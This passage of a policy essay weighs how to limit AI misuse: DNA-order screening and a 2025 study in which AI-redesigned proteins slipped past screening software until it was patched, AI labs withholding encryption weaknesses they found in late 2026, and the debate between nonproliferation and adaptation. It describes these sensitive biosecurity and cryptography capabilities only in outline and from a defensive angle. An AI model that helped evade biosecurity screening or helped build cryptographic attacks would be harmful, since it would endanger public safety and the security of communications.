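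In biology, the nearest equivalent to patching is screening. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works on the material and not the information, so it can catch a buyer whose instructions came from an open-weight model. But AI can also weaken it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software overlooked their genes. They told the software's makers before publishing, and repaired versions caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. (They ran the tests on computers and did not make the proteins.)

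One supplier that doesn't screen can undo much of this, because a buyer needs only one. Screening also can't stop a state laboratory that already has the organism.

### Withholding a discovery about encryption

In the encryption dispute of late 2026, the companies had to decide whether to withhold something they had learned from their models. Encryption depends on mathematical problems too hard to solve in practice. Cryptographers expect that quantum computers, if anyone builds large enough ones, will solve some of the problems in use today, so they have designed post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics.

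On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American government's post-quantum standards. They told the government promptly. They are withholding their methods and exact discoveries, have restricted who can see them, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

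This is compatible with the NSA's warning of a "significant threat", because a weakness that is harmless now can become dangerous in a few years. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* also reports the warning. VandeHei reports that the companies haven't broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Their statement announced no pause, and they appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP report. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work, VandeHei writes. This is a serious argument for a pause, since neither company can reliably keep out a top state intelligence service,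 and a pause would leave fewer discoveries to steal.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, makes the case against a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants researchers to take care over how they disclose dangerous discoveries and to coordinate with governments. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

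Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her argument because it suggests that other laboratories with similar models could do the same. How soon they could do so is less clear. Both companies were using unreleased models, and a rival several months behind might need those months to catch up. A pause during that time would limit the number of secrets worth stealing, but defenders would also learn less about which systems to replace first.

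The answer may differ between old and new encryption. Users of old encryption already know they should replace it, so finding another weakness adds little to that advice and gives a thief more to take. Research on new encryption is more valuable to defenders, because they are about to depend on it for decades and can still change the design easily. HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents, strengthens that case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described an attack that made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, by ITWeb's account. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards competition the next day. Nobody was relying on it, so Anthropic could publish everything.

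A third set of results fell between these two cases. On 30 November Anthropic released papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The main paper describes a quantum attack that beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Before that, Anthropic had shown drafts to the government and outside cryptographers, and rumours spread that AI had cracked encryption. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the mathematician Elliot Glazer accused everyone who had kept the secret of causing "unnecessary panic". Thezvi replies that critics wrongly took one harmless result as proof that nothing else was going on. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) also defends delaying disclosure that could do harm.

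No one can withhold a discovery for long. Announcing that a weakness exists shows other researchers that the search is worth their time, and defenders' repairs may hint at where to look. The NSA has asked operators of national security systems to list every place they use vulnerable encryption and to plan for new hardware where software updates won't be enough, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. This work will take years in some systems, and it can't protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded and may be able to read later.

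### Nonproliferation or adaptation

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states should keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors much as they restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They would track advanced chips as governments track enriched uranium, guard weights like weapons secrets, and require safeguards in the models the public uses. They think even rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither wants terrorists to have such weapons. (The paper is better known for its idea that states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, which RAND experts thought rested on "optimistic assumptions", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).)

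Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, rejects the comparison with nuclear nonproliferation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Enriched uranium stays hard to make, but the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability keeps falling. A government that wanted to keep a capability restricted would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and eventually everyone's. Toner therefore proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for when anyone can have it.

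A chip control can quickly lose its effect. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed about every eight months, as they did from 2012 to 2023, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in two years and about 160 in four. A control that kept a group below 1,000 chips would prevent that training run for a little over two years, or less if chips also improved.

Supporters of nonproliferation can accept this calculation and still reply that two years is a long time. They could add that the measures only have to stop groups with far fewer resources than China, and that defenders have no good way to adapt to some dangers. A new virus, for example, could spread around the world before anyone had made enough vaccine. Toner's approach also has to rely on delay in such cases. The two sides would then disagree about how much intrusion and secrecy a longer delay would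 justify, and they would disagree more strongly as the delay became harder to maintain.

The value of a delay depends on how long repairs take. Suppose an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed one after G months, and a defender who starts repairs on the first day needs R months to finish them. The defender is then exposed for R − G months, or not at all if R is smaller than G. The repair times below are invented, but the five-month delay is within AISI's estimate of the current gap.

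| Defender | Time needed | Exposed if the delay is 5 months | Exposed if the delay is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital group | 7 months | 2 months | 0 |
| Small waterworks | 60 months | 55 months | 52 months |

The main weakness of the adaptation argument is that the defenders who most need extra time often can't use it. Three more months help the hospitals a great deal but the waterworks very little. Defenders also start preparing at different times. A Glasswing partner started on the first day, but a town council with no access to Mythos may not have known there was anything to prepare for.

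In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge reform of institutions. They expect AI to be transformative, but they think how soon its effects arrive will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and creates single points of failure. An example came in the summer of 2026, when one government order took two models away from all their users in an evening.

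Slow institutions also complicate the remedy Kapoor and colleagues propose, which is preparation. A gang of three can adopt a new model overnight, while a water utility has to find the money, hire a contractor and wait until demand is low enough to shut down a pump. If organisations adapt slowly, so will the targets, which strengthens the case for limiting access in the meantime. The argument for preparation is strong for much of cybersecurity, where repairs are long overdue and would be worth making even if AI stopped improving. It is weaker for engineered diseases, because preparation could take years and a single failure could be catastrophic.

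Uren takes the Five Eyes statement as an admission that governments can no longer reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-meaning users, and he calls trying to do so "an unwinnable battle". The agencies urged companies to prepare but didn't say this, and their advice would also make sense if access limits could gain a few months. The American government was still trying to limit access. Its export order against Anthropic was in force when the NSA signed the statement, and four days later OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6.

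Uren is probably right about ordinary hacking, because the models the man in Addis Ababa used are no longer exceptional. Access limits are more likely to work where the best closed models are still clearly ahead, as in long attacks that a model carries out alone, or where an attacker must also buy a material from a supplier. Biological weapons require such materials, so screening DNA orders can still help after a model's weights have spread.
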